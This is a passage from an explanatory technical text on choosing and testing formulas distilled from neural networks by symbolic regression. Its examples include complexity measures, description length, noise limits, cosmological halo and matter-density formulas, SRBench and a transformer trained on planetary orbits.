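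One way to avoid choosing a formula that is too short is to apply the score only to formulas whose error is within, say, 1.5 times the lowest on the list. On the 2020 list, this leaves the formulas with complexities 20 and 22, and the score picks 20. On the 2026 list, it leaves 18 and 20, and the score picks 18.

Another option is to add a fixed penalty per unit of complexity to the error and choose the formula with the lowest total. Cranmer describes this as the traditional way to penalise long formulas. On the 2020 list, any penalty between about 0.23 and 11.9 selects the formula with complexity 20, and this stability is some evidence for that formula. However, the penalty has the units of the error, so a network whose messages were ten times larger would need a penalty ten times higher. The selection score avoids this problem because it uses a ratio of errors.

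### Different formulas for the same thing

Two rows on a list, or two results from different searches, can look different for reasons that have nothing to do with the law.

They may be algebraically equal. The complexities in the 2020 list match a count in which division costs two units and every other symbol costs one, with r³ written as r × r × r. By that count, the formula at complexity 20 is longer than it needs to be, because m₂ appears twice. Written as

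(6.07 + m₂(19.9Δx − 154Δy))/r³,

it is the same function with the same error, but its complexity is 18. It would replace the less accurate formula now at 18, and its score would be 0.66, well above the 0.435 of the formula that the rule actually picks. The outcome therefore depended on whether the search happened to factor out m₂.

*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) ranks ten expressions instead of returning one. For an energy formula from Feynman's lectures, all ten reduced to 0.250mω²x² + 0.250mω₀²x² in one run with little noise, and to 0.250mx²(ω² + ω₀²) in a run with more noise. The two forms are equal, but with squares written as products, the first has 23 nodes and the second has 15. Computer algebra can detect that such formulas are equal, so it is worth simplifying and factoring every formula on a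 front before comparing complexities.

Two formulas may also be different functions that agree only where the data lie. Suppose a component computes 3eˣ and the recorded inputs run from 1.5 to 2.5. Over that range, 5.76x² stays within 4 per cent of 3eˣ, so if the network is off by 5 per cent, its outputs may fit either formula equally well. But at x = 6, 3eˣ is about 1,210 and 5.76x² is about 207. Recording more points between 1.5 and 2.5 would not help much, because a network's errors are the same at every evaluation and don't average out like random noise. Only inputs from a wider range can distinguish the formulas, and the network must have learned the function over that range too.

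Finally, two formulas may differ only by a transformation that the network's structure allows, such as the linear mixing and constant offset of a graph network's messages. For example, the 2020 formula with coefficients of 19.9 and −154 and the 2026 formula with coefficients near 0.01 describe the same force law. More data cannot show that one is better, so a researcher has to ignore the coefficients and compare the powers and variables.

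### What counts as simple

The pair 3eˣ and 5.76x² also illustrates how the measure of complexity can change the result. By plain node count, the exponential is simpler:

| Measure | 3eˣ | 5.76x² |
|---|---|---|
| Every node counts 1 | 4 | 5 |
| exp counts 3, other nodes 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Every node counts 1, with squaring as a single operator | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the exponential fits slightly better. Under the plain count it is also simpler, so 5.76x² drops off the front, and a reader of the list would never learn that it was a close competitor. With the higher weight for exp, both formulas stay on the front. The weights therefore affect which formulas are listed as well as which one is chosen.

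Researchers usually choose operator weights by judgement, including the triple weight that Cranmer and colleagues give to exp. Cranmer points out that models in epidemiology often contain exponentials but rarely Bessel functions, which are more common in classical physics. Using weights suited to one field may therefore lead researchers to miss the right formula in another.

The weights can instead come from existing equations. The Bayesian machine scientist, a search program from 2020, does this by assigning each formula m a prior probability, meaning its plausibility before anyone has looked at the data. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, give it as

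p(m) ∝ exp[−Σₒ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)],

where nₒ is the number of times that operation o appears in the formula. The program sets the constants α and β so that the average number of each operation per formula, and the spread around that average, match a collection of published equations. Operations that are rare in the collection become expensive, and the squared term makes each repetition cost more than the last. For 3eˣ, the cost is that of one multiplication and one exponential. For 5.76x², it is that of two multiplications. Which is simpler now depends on how common exponentials are in the collection, and a collection from epidemiology could reverse the order given by one from mechanics.

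### Description length

Node count and error have different units, so a score or penalty is needed to trade one against the other. Description length measures both in bits. Suppose we want to send the recorded outputs to someone who already has the inputs. We could send a formula, its constants, and the corrections that turn the formula's outputs into the recorded ones. A longer formula takes more bits to send but can shorten the corrections, and the best formula is the one that gives the shortest total message.

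Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues use the approximation

H(m) = (N/2) ln(2πe s²) + ((k + 1)/2) ln N − ln p(m),

where N is the number of data points, s² the mean squared error and k the number of fitted constants. The first term is the cost of the corrections, the second is the cost of the constants (with one extra for the noise level), and the third is the cost of the formula's form. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A formula's probability given the data is proportional to e⁻ᴴ, so a formula that is 3 nats shorter than another is about 20 times as probable. Two other search programs, AI Feynman 2.0 and Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, also use description length.

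Applying description length to the 2020 list would give a very different result. The search used 5,000 samples. If s is proportional to the printed error, moving from complexity 12 to 20 shortens the corrections by 5,000 × ln(160.3/18.4), or about 10,800 nats. The two extra constants take only 8.5 nats, and the four extra operations are unlikely to take more than a few dozen, so the total description is much shorter at complexity 20. It is shorter still at complexity 22, where the 2.4 per cent smaller error shortens the corrections by about 120 nats, while the extra constant takes 4.3 nats and the extra addition perhaps a few more.

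The preference for longer formulas is a problem for distillation. The formula for H treats every error as independent random noise, which can be a fair assumption for measurements. But a network's deviations from the law are systematic, and a researcher can record as many samples as they like. With 5,000 samples, a term that adds 10 nats to the description length needs to reduce the error by only 0.2 per cent to offset them, and with 500,000 samples, by only 0.002 per cent. Given enough samples, minimising description length will select a formula that reproduces the network's mistakes over the simpler law that the network approximates. The selection score avoids this problem because it does not depend on the number of samples.

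For distillation, it is more useful to put each formula back into the network and pick the simplest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the network's predictions on held-out data. Description length is better suited to searches on the original measurements.

### When noise makes the formula unrecoverable

If the data are noisy enough, no rule for choosing can find the true formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues studied where this limit lies. They took two formulas in two variables, drew the inputs at random between −2 and 2, and added normally distributed noise to the outputs. They ran the Bayesian machine scientist on data sets of 25 to 400 points. This program moves between formulas by random changes and visits each in proportion to its probability. They counted the true formula as learnable from a data set if the program visited no formula with a shorter description length.

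For one of the formulas, 40 data sets of 100 points were generated at each noise level. The true formula was always learnable when the standard deviation of the noise was below about 0.6. Above that level, another formula was more plausible than the true one for some data sets, and above 2, for nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas the program visited were trivial or very simple, such as a constant.

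A comparison of the true formula with a constant explains the limit. Let δ² be the variance of the true function over the sampled inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ the number of nats by which the true formula's form costs more than that of a constant. Using the true formula shortens the corrections by (N/2) ln(1 + δ²/σ²). It costs Δ for its form and ((k − 1)/2) ln N for its additional constants. The two sides balance at

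σ² = δ² / (exp[(2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)/N] − 1).

For a function with δ = 1, three constants and Δ = 20 (an invented value), the limit is σ = 0.43 with 25 points, 1.25 with 100 and 2.7 with 400. For large data sets, the limit grows roughly as the square root of N, so enough data can overcome any finite amount of noise.

This is an upper bound, because some other formula may score better than the true one at a lower noise level than the constant does. A small term is especially easy to lose. If a term varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 and adds a penalty of 10 nats, including its constant, the same calculation with 100 points gives a noise limit of 0.11. At noise levels between 0.11 and the limit for the whole function, a search may find most of the formula but miss that term. Even so, Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that the bound was close to the observed limit for both formulas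 and all sizes of data set.

They conclude that beyond the limit no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. But a researcher who knows that a force obeys a certain symmetry can rule out many competitors in advance, which in effect shortens the description of the true formula and raises the limit. A network trained on the same noisy data can't overcome the limit merely by smoothing them. It can help only to the extent that its structure or training adds correct knowledge about the system.

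Good predictions don't show that a search has stayed within the limit. In the experiments, the most plausible formula predicted new data almost as well as possible when the noise was low. It did so again when the noise was so high that the formula was wrong, because the noise was then much larger than the difference between the right and wrong formulas. Relative to the noise, predictions were worst near the limit. Small neural networks trained on the same data did as well at high noise, but at low noise their errors stopped shrinking because they could not interpolate exactly between the data points.

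*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) extends these results by describing what happens near the limit, where a group of formulas can have similar description lengths but explain the data in incompatible ways. Statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set. Choosing a single formula is then arbitrary, and averaging the predictions of several is safer.

*Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) applies the approach to differential equations. When the program had to estimate rates of change from the measurements, even low noise made the true equation unlearnable. Smoothing made the method more resistant to noise but less likely to find the equation when there was little noise. A version that integrates each candidate equation and compares the result directly with the measurements could learn the true equation at much higher noise levels, so much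 of the apparent limit came from how the earlier methods processed the data.

### Reporting the choice

Printing the whole front lets readers see how close the choice was. For their physics-informed networks, Tan and colleagues print one formula per system, each of complexity 13. With their operators, adding the phase that the oscillator formula lacks would raise the complexity to 15, and the full solution has a complexity of 17. The whole front would show whether the search found a formula with the phase that the researchers did not choose, or never found one.

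The front also shows which features recur across formulas. On the 2020 list, every formula of complexity 12 or higher contains r³ and m₂, while the constants and the Δx term appear in only some of them. The evidence for r³ and m₂ is therefore stronger than for any single formula.

Repeating the search with new random seeds tests whether the program missed a better form, such as the factored formula of complexity 18. Retraining the network with new seeds is a separate test that takes more computation. If repeated searches on one network give the same formula but searches on different networks give different ones, the variation comes from the networks. Comparisons between networks must allow for the permitted transformations.

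Varying the weights takes little effort. A researcher can run the search once with exp counted as one unit and once as three, and do the same for any other operator in the chosen formula. If the choice changes, the data alone do not determine which formula to choose, and the report should include both formulas along with a range of inputs on which they disagree.

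## Finding new formulas in cosmological simulations

About 85 per cent of the matter in the universe is dark matter. It gathers into clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars and galaxies. Cosmologists can simulate this process, but nobody knows an exact formula that relates a halo to its surroundings. Researchers who distil a formula from a simulation can't check it against a true law, as they could for springs or gravity. They have to judge it by how large its errors are, how well it works on new data and whether anyone can explain it.

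### Predicting the density around a halo

Cranmer and colleagues used the final, present-day step of one simulation, which contains 215,854 halos. For each halo they calculated the overdensity

δ = (ρ − ρ̄)/ρ̄,

where ρ is the smoothed density of matter at the halo's centre and ρ̄ is the average density. A halo with δ = 1 lies in a region twice as dense as average. The task was to predict δ from the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours.

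The graph network linked all halos within 50 distance units of each other (one unit is about 3 million light-years). This made 30,437,218 directed links, or 141 messages to each halo on average. Cranmer and colleagues give 71 neighbours per halo, which seems to count each pair only once. The L1 penalty had left only one message entry in use, so each neighbour contributed a single number to the sum.

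The searches on the edge and node models, followed by refitting, gave

δᵢ ≈ −0.156 + eᵢ/(3.80 + 0.0809Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (0.438 + Mⱼ)/(7.06 + (15.5rᵢⱼ)^20.3),

where M is a halo's mass and rᵢⱼ the distance between two halos. Cranmer and colleagues compared this with a hand-designed formula based on established reasoning in cosmology. It adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units, multiplies the total by 0.0529 + 0.000927Mᵢ and subtracts 0.0376.

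| Formula | Inputs | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant | none | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | masses, positions | 0.121 |
| Distilled, without masses | velocities, positions | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | masses, positions | 0.0882 |

The distilled formula with masses has an error 27 per cent lower than the hand-designed one. But it has seven fitted constants, six of them independent, while the hand-designed formula has three and a radius fixed in advance. A fairer comparison would use a hand-designed formula whose radius is also fitted.

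The version without masses has a similar form but uses the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that speed can stand in for mass because heavier halos accelerate their neighbours more. This version does about as well as the hand-designed formula, which uses masses. However, Cranmer and colleagues don't report how well a plain count of nearby halos would do, which needs neither masses nor speeds.

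### Reading the formula from its constants

Cranmer and colleagues describe each neighbour's contribution as falling with distance. With an exponent of 20.3, it falls so abruptly that it is almost a step. The two terms in the denominator of eᵢ are equal when

r = 7.06^(1/20.3)/15.5 ≈ 0.071,

and at this distance a neighbour counts half as much as it would at the centre. The version without masses has different constants, including an exponent of 13.21, but the same half-weight distance. The weights on either side of it are:

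| Distance divided by 0.071 | Weight, with masses | Weight, without masses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The distilled formula with masses thus largely adds up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-designed formula does. If both halos have a mass of 1 in the formulas' units, a neighbour well inside the sphere raises δ by nearly the same amount in each, 0.052 in the distilled formula and 0.054 in the hand-designed one.

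The sphere may be the region over which Cranmer and colleagues smoothed the density to define δ, though they don't say so and this is an inference from their published constants. The radius of 0.071 can't be in the distance units above, because a sphere that small would hardly ever contain a second halo. They must have rescaled the positions, but they don't give the scale. They may have divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step before training a network. For halos spread evenly over a box of width L, the standard deviation is L/√12, or 289 units in a box 1,000 units wide. In that case, the radius would be 0.071 × 289 = 20.5 units.

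The number of links is consistent with a box of about this size. If the halos were spread evenly, each with 141 neighbours within 50 units, 215,854 of them would fill a box about 930 units wide. Real halos cluster, so the actual box should be somewhat wider. A radius of 20.5 is very close to the 20 units that Cranmer and colleagues call the smoothing radius in the hand-designed formula.

If this is right, the network mostly recovered the definition of its target. That would be a smaller discovery about dark matter but still a success for the method, because the network had links out to 50 units and had to learn from the data how far out to count. One could check this directly by smoothing the density over 10 or 30 units and repeating the procedure. If the radius in the formula changed to match, it would come from the definition of δ.

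The constant 0.438 and the role of the central halo's mass, Mᵢ, in the formula would remain to be explained. The constant gives every neighbour some influence regardless of its mass, and might represent matter that accompanies halos but lies outside them. Raising Mᵢ from 1 to 10 reduces the neighbours' influence by 16 per cent in the distilled formula but increases it by 15 per cent in the hand-designed one. Cranmer and colleagues say that the form captures a known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment, but leave a detailed interpretation to a future study.

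### Withholding the densest halos

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the halos for which δ was above 1, about 20 per cent of the total. The search returned the same form, and the refitted constants differed from the earlier ones by at most 5 per cent. The mean errors were:

| Model | Halos used in training | Withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

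The network was more accurate on the halos it was trained on, so the formula had lost some real information as well as any overfitting. On the withheld halos, the formula's error was 37 per cent lower than the network's. The sphere would explain this if δ depends mainly on the mass inside a fixed radius. A formula that adds up this mass should keep working in denser regions, whereas the node model had no training examples from them.

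The test shows only that this formula extrapolated better than this network to denser regions of the same simulation. All the halos formed under the same cosmological parameters, and Cranmer and colleagues report only one network and one way of splitting the data. They don't report the hand-designed formula's error on the withheld halos. That formula is also a sum of nearby masses and might have extrapolated just as well, in which case the advantage would come from using a short formula and not from distilling one from a network.

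### Estimating how much matter a universe contains

In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) applied distillation to a property of a whole simulated universe, the matter density parameter Ωₘ. This is the fraction of the universe's energy density that consists of matter. They trained a graph network on simulated boxes about 120 million light-years wide, in which Ωₘ ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The network received the positions and speeds of the halos, but not their masses or directions of motion.

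An earlier network from the same group, which *Robust field-level inference with dark matter halos* (2022) describes, could already estimate Ωₘ with an error of about 6 per cent. To make the network easier to distil, Shao and colleagues reduced it to one round of messages with two entries each, and combined messages only by adding them. This raised the error from 5.6 to about 6.4 per cent. They then fitted five formulas: two for the edge model, two for the node model and one for the final MLP. Together, the formulas had an error of 6.7 per cent. (Always answering 0.3 would give about 44 per cent.)

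The formulas are not easy to interpret. One of those for the node model is

1.21^vᵢ × 0.77^(3.29Σe₁ + Σe₂) + 0.12,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two message entries and vᵢ is the halo's speed after subtracting 189 km/s and dividing by a velocity scale. Shao and colleagues attempt a physical explanation only for the edge formulas, and they call it speculative.

Shao and colleagues had also edited the edge formulas by hand. The search returned various combinations of the two halos' speeds, which they replaced with the difference vᵢ − vⱼ so that the formulas would treat both halos alike. The edit improved the accuracy, which is some evidence for it. But they later cite the presence of vᵢ − vⱼ as an indication of what the network uses, although they put it there themselves. They also interpret it as a relative speed that reflects the strength of gravity between two halos, but a difference between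 speeds is not a relative speed. Two halos moving in opposite directions at 200 km/s have a relative speed of 400 km/s but a speed difference of zero.

The evidence for robustness is stronger. Shao and colleagues trained the network only on simulations from one program, Gadget. The formulas were about as accurate on halos from five other programs that simulate gravity, and on halos from simulations that include gas and star formation. Their accuracy therefore doesn't depend on Gadget's numerical errors. The choice of inputs also affects robustness. According to *Robust field-level inference with dark matter halos*, adding each halo's concentration and maximum circular velocity gave the earlier network more information but made it unreliable on simulations from other programs.

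### From halos to galaxies

Telescopes observe galaxies, not dark matter halos, so Shao and colleagues also applied the formulas to simulated galaxies. Neither the network nor the formulas worked at first. The formulas became accurate after they retuned the velocity scale, which had been 129.2 km/s for halos, separately for each set of simulations:

| Simulations | Velocity scale (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, catalogues of 1,000–6,000 galaxies |
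|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.17% | 12.24% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The last column leaves out catalogues with far more or fewer galaxies than there were halos in the training data. The formulas add up contributions from every galaxy, so they tend to underestimate Ωₘ when a catalogue has too few galaxies and overestimate it when there are too many.

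SWIFT-EAGLE has the smallest error but is the weakest test. Ωₘ is 0.3 in all its simulations, so tuning one constant can bring the average prediction close to that value. SB28 is more informative because it uses the same model of galaxy formation as IllustrisTNG but varies 28 cosmological and astrophysical parameters. Its best velocity scale is almost identical to that of IllustrisTNG, so the scale seems to depend more on how a program models galaxies than on the parameter values.

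This is a serious obstacle to using the formulas on real observations. Shao and colleagues tuned the scale with simulations whose Ωₘ they knew, but in the real universe Ωₘ is the unknown. They leave the question of how to set the scale to future work. The results also don't show whether the formulas extrapolate to galaxies better than the network does. The network takes the same rescaled speeds as input, so a fair comparison would retune its velocity scale too.

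### Cosmological formulas fitted without a network

Researchers have found other new formulas in cosmology by applying symbolic regression directly to simulation data, without distilling a neural network. In *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2022) looked for a better way to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters. Hot gas in a cluster changes the energy of light left over from the early universe, and astronomers measure the total effect as a quantity Y. The standard estimate is that mass is proportional to Y^(3/5).

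Their data included only about 200 clusters in the mass range of interest, too few to train a deep network well. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to find the variables that mattered most. PySR then fitted a correction to the standard estimate:

M ∝ Y^(3/5)(1 − 0.4c),

where c is the share of the cluster's gas that lies within half its radius. If two clusters have the same Y, and c is 0.5 in one and 0.3 in the other, the formula makes the first about 9 per cent lighter. For large clusters, the correction reduced the scatter in the estimated masses by 20 to 30 per cent.

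Delgado, Wadekar and colleagues (2021) used the same approach in *Modeling the galaxy-halo connection with machine learning* to predict how many galaxies a halo contains. Standard models use only the halo's mass. The random forest identified two more properties, the density of the surroundings and how unevenly matter pulls on the halo from different directions. The researchers then used symbolic regression to add both to the standard model, which made the simulated galaxy clustering more accurate.

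### Explanation and later use

The cluster formula has the clearest physical explanation. Processes such as cooling and outbursts from black holes disturb the gas in a cluster's core more than the gas further out, and the factor 1 − 0.4c gives the core less weight. Wadekar and colleagues tested this by calculating Y without the cores, which reduced the scatter by a similar amount. The best constant varies, and 0.8 worked better than 0.4 in simulations with the SIMBA model. The team also found a more accurate formula but preferred this one because astronomers can measure its inputs more easily. In a later paper, they modelled lower-mass clusters.

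The later papers make more use of the 2020 method than of the halo formula it produced. Wadekar and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2020 paper, list the formula among earlier applications of symbolic regression. Delgado and colleagues needed the density around each halo as an input, but measured it directly from the simulated matter in a sphere around the halo. Anyone with the full simulation can do this, so a formula for δ is most useful when only the halos are known.

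Alongside their matter-density equation, Shao and colleagues cite a competing method from a companion paper, in which de Santi and others trained a network directly on galaxies. The network reached comparable accuracy across five galaxy-formation programs without the step from halos to galaxies that forced Shao and colleagues to retune their formulas.

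## Checking whether the formula is exact

A distilled formula is three steps away from the law it is meant to express. The formula approximates the network, the network approximates the data, and the data reflect the law only through noise, missing variables and a limited range of conditions. If F, N, D and T are the values that the formula, the network, the data and the true law give for the same input, then

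F − T = (F − N) + (N − D) + (D − T).

Any of the three differences can be large while the other two are small, so each needs its own test:

| Gap | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Formula to network (F − N) | Compare the two on inputs that the search did not use, then put the formula into the network | The network's predictions get much worse |
| Network to data (N − D) | Measure the network's error on held-out data | The error is close to that of a constant, or is large in one region |
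| Data to law (D − T) | Compare with the law if it is known, or collect data under new conditions | The formula fits the old data but not the new |

The gap between the data and the law that produced them is the hardest to test. Recording more outputs from the network does not narrow it, and above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone.

### What benchmarks count as exact

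When the law is known, "exact" still needs a definition. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, introduced SRBench, a public set of test problems for search programs. A formula g solves a problem with true formula f if g is not a constant and either

f − g = a or f/g = b,

where a and b are constants and b is not zero. The formula may therefore be off by a constant or by a constant factor.

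Under the SRBench definition, a formula may differ from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor, but not both. If the true formula is f, then g = 2f + 3 fails because neither g − f nor g/f is constant. A correct message from a graph network, such as (aΔx + bΔy)m₂/r³ + c, would usually fail too, because it mixes two force components and adds an offset. Anyone who applies the definition to distillation has to widen it to cover the transformations that the network's structure permits. The check also relies on computer algebra, which sometimes fails to recognise that two formulas are equal.

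La Cava and colleagues ran 14 programs on 130 problems with known formulas, most of them from Feynman's lectures on physics. Without noise, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53 per cent of the time and the next best program 27 per cent. At the highest of three noise levels, four other programs did better than AI Feynman. Operon was the most accurate program on real-world data. But it found few exact formulas for the 130 problems, even though many of its candidates had nearly perfect test scores.

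Recovery rates depend heavily on the problems and on the information given to the program. *Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (Bruneton, 2025) reports a rate of 91.6 per cent on 117 of the Feynman equations with a program that also uses the units of the variables. On the newer benchmark *ERBench* (2026), PySR recovered about 30 per cent of the equations and the other five programs almost none. All these rates come from searches on data generated directly from a formula. In a search on a network's outputs, the network's errors are an added difficulty.

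Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, revised SRBench. They raised the number of programs to 25 and the number of runs per problem from 10 to 30, and cut the data sets from 252 to 24. Twelve of these concern scientific relationships, and several contain historical measurements, such as Hubble's from 1929. Instead of a percentage of exact solutions, Aldeia and colleagues compare each program's formulas with the accepted one on both length and accuracy. They count only one accepted law as recovered, Leavitt's relation between the period and brightness of certain stars. For the Hubble data, they warn that a longer formula with a better score is often fitting the noise. (The name "SRBench 2.0" is ambiguous, because Cava Lab's *SRBench* project page applies it to what appears to be the 2021 edition, while Aldeia and colleagues use it for their own.)

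### A formula that fits six planets

One of the revised benchmark's data sets contains the six planets known to Kepler. If a is a planet's average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's, and P its period in years, then Kepler's third law is P = a^1.5. The closest formula that any program found was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

with an R² of 1.00. Here a and the output are standardised, which means rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The constants fit the planets almost perfectly if the training set was Venus, Earth, Jupiter and Saturn. This is an inference from the published formula, but it allows a conversion back to years:

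| Planet | True period | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Venus | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Mars | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| Jupiter | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Uranus | 84.0 | 42.5 |
| Neptune | 164.8 | 43.1 |

A test on fresh inputs would have used Mercury and Mars, and the formula predicts both to within about 4 per cent. It fails badly for Uranus and Neptune, which lie far outside the training range. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the formula's output never exceeds 43 years.

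Standardising the data also made the law harder to find. In the original units, a^1.5 has three nodes. In the standardised variables it becomes 0.583(a + 1.144)^1.5 − 0.916, which has nine nodes, only one fewer than the tanh formula.

### Further tests

Replacing a component of the network with its formula tests whether the formula's errors matter for the final prediction. The researcher should measure the prediction error before any retraining, because retraining can hide a wrong formula. This error should then be compared with the original network's error and with the error when the component is replaced by its average output. A good formula gives an error close to the original network's.

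Fitted constants are evidence that a formula is exact when they are close to values the law would require. Suppose a program that could choose any exponent returned 2.99. If all exponents in that region were equally likely, the chance of being within 0.02 of a whole number would be 4 per cent. This test is uninformative if the operators allow only whole-number powers, as in Tan and colleagues' search on force laws. The exponents of 20.3 and 13.21 in Cranmer and colleagues' dark matter formulas don't match any expected value.

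The form should also survive new random seeds, both for the search and, more importantly, for training the network.

Checking units and limiting cases requires no new data. An expression such as eʳ makes no physical sense unless a constant first cancels the units of r. A gravitational force should be zero when either mass is zero, and should approach zero as the distance grows. The tanh formula can be rejected without data on Uranus because it fails at both extremes of distance, giving a period of −0.2 years at zero distance and at most 43 years at large distances.

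### The transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token.

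The transformer predicted unseen systems very well, with an R² above 0.9999 and a mean squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would not move.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the same transformer further to output the size of the gravitational force. They used 9,000 systems with one planet each and tested it on 1,000 others. To make the task easier, they included two known forces from each test system in the training data, and tested only at points similar to those in training. They ran PySR on the predicted forces, with the two masses and the distance as inputs, for five random samples of 1,000 points. The true law is m₁m₂/r². Up to a constant factor, the search returned:

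| Sample | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The simplest tests rule out all five formulas. Three don't contain the distance, although distance alone could change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000 in these systems. The formula for sample 4 adds a distance to the inverse of a mass. Planets in the simulations have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the formula for either sample 2 or sample 5 is practically constant, depending on whether m₁ or m₂ is the planet's mass.

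As a control, Vafa and colleagues built a simple model that receives the true masses, positions and velocities and averages the forces at the two most similar training points. Running the same search on this model's predictions gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the search settings alone do not explain the transformer's failure. They also trained a new transformer only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in case the small planets had made the problem too hard. For this transformer, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

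A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas for these predictions than for the transformer's, and Vafa and colleagues think this may be because the experiment used fewer solar systems.

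The experiment gives good evidence that the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law. The evidence is weaker for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion, that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five samples are random draws from the predictions of one trained model, and therefore from a single function. If a search returns five unrelated formulas for one function, probably none of them describes it well. Their table doesn't give the formulas' errors, so we don't know how closely the formulas match the network. The formulas also describe what the transformer learned to output in the second round of training, not a component it used to predict orbits.

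### Which changes to the training help

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, first in the published transformer's tokens. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together in space. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the coordinates from the learned vectors, the R² was only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly will struggle to compute distances, and therefore forces.

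The learned map was more accurate with fewer bins. In tests on simple waves, its error, 1 − R², scaled roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate when the network predicts many steps in a row. After they added random noise to the input positions during training, networks with ordinary coordinates predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of data they tested.

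These changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten the context, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that receives only the last two positions therefore lacks just one quantity, the acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it. Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read from the networks' internal values with a linear formula:

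| Context | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing one that represented the force less precisely.

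Liu and colleagues have not yet recovered the law. They did not extract a formula, and a linear probe can only find a quantity that the researcher already knows to look for. Their problem was also easier than the original one. Every orbit had the same central mass, so there was no dependence on the masses to learn. By limiting the context to two positions, they also assumed that acceleration depends only on the present state, though this assumption is much weaker than those used to recover gravity from the Solar System.

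### When the formula beats the network

A formula sometimes predicts the true values better than the network it came from. This happened with the Lorenz system on new trajectories, and with the densest dark matter halos when Cranmer and colleagues withheld them from training. Suppose the true value at some input is 100, the network gives 90 and the formula gives 99. The formula is then within 1 of the true value but differs from the network by 9.

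This is a good outcome for a physicist who used the network to find the formula, because the short formula leaves out some of the network's mistakes. But for someone who wants to know how the network will behave, the formula is misleading where the network fails. An engineer who used the formula to check the network before relying on it would conclude that the network's output was nearly right when it was 10 per cent too low.

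Whether to refit the constants also depends on what the formula is for. Refitting them to the original data makes the formula describe the real system more accurately, but it may then match the network less closely. Someone who wants to describe the network should keep the constants fitted to its outputs.

Where the formula and the network disagree, new measurements can show which is right. If the measurements match the formula, the network has made an error that the formula leaves out. If they match the network, the formula has missed a real effect. The halo formula seems to leave out the network's errors on some halos and miss real effects on others.

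### When to call a formula exact

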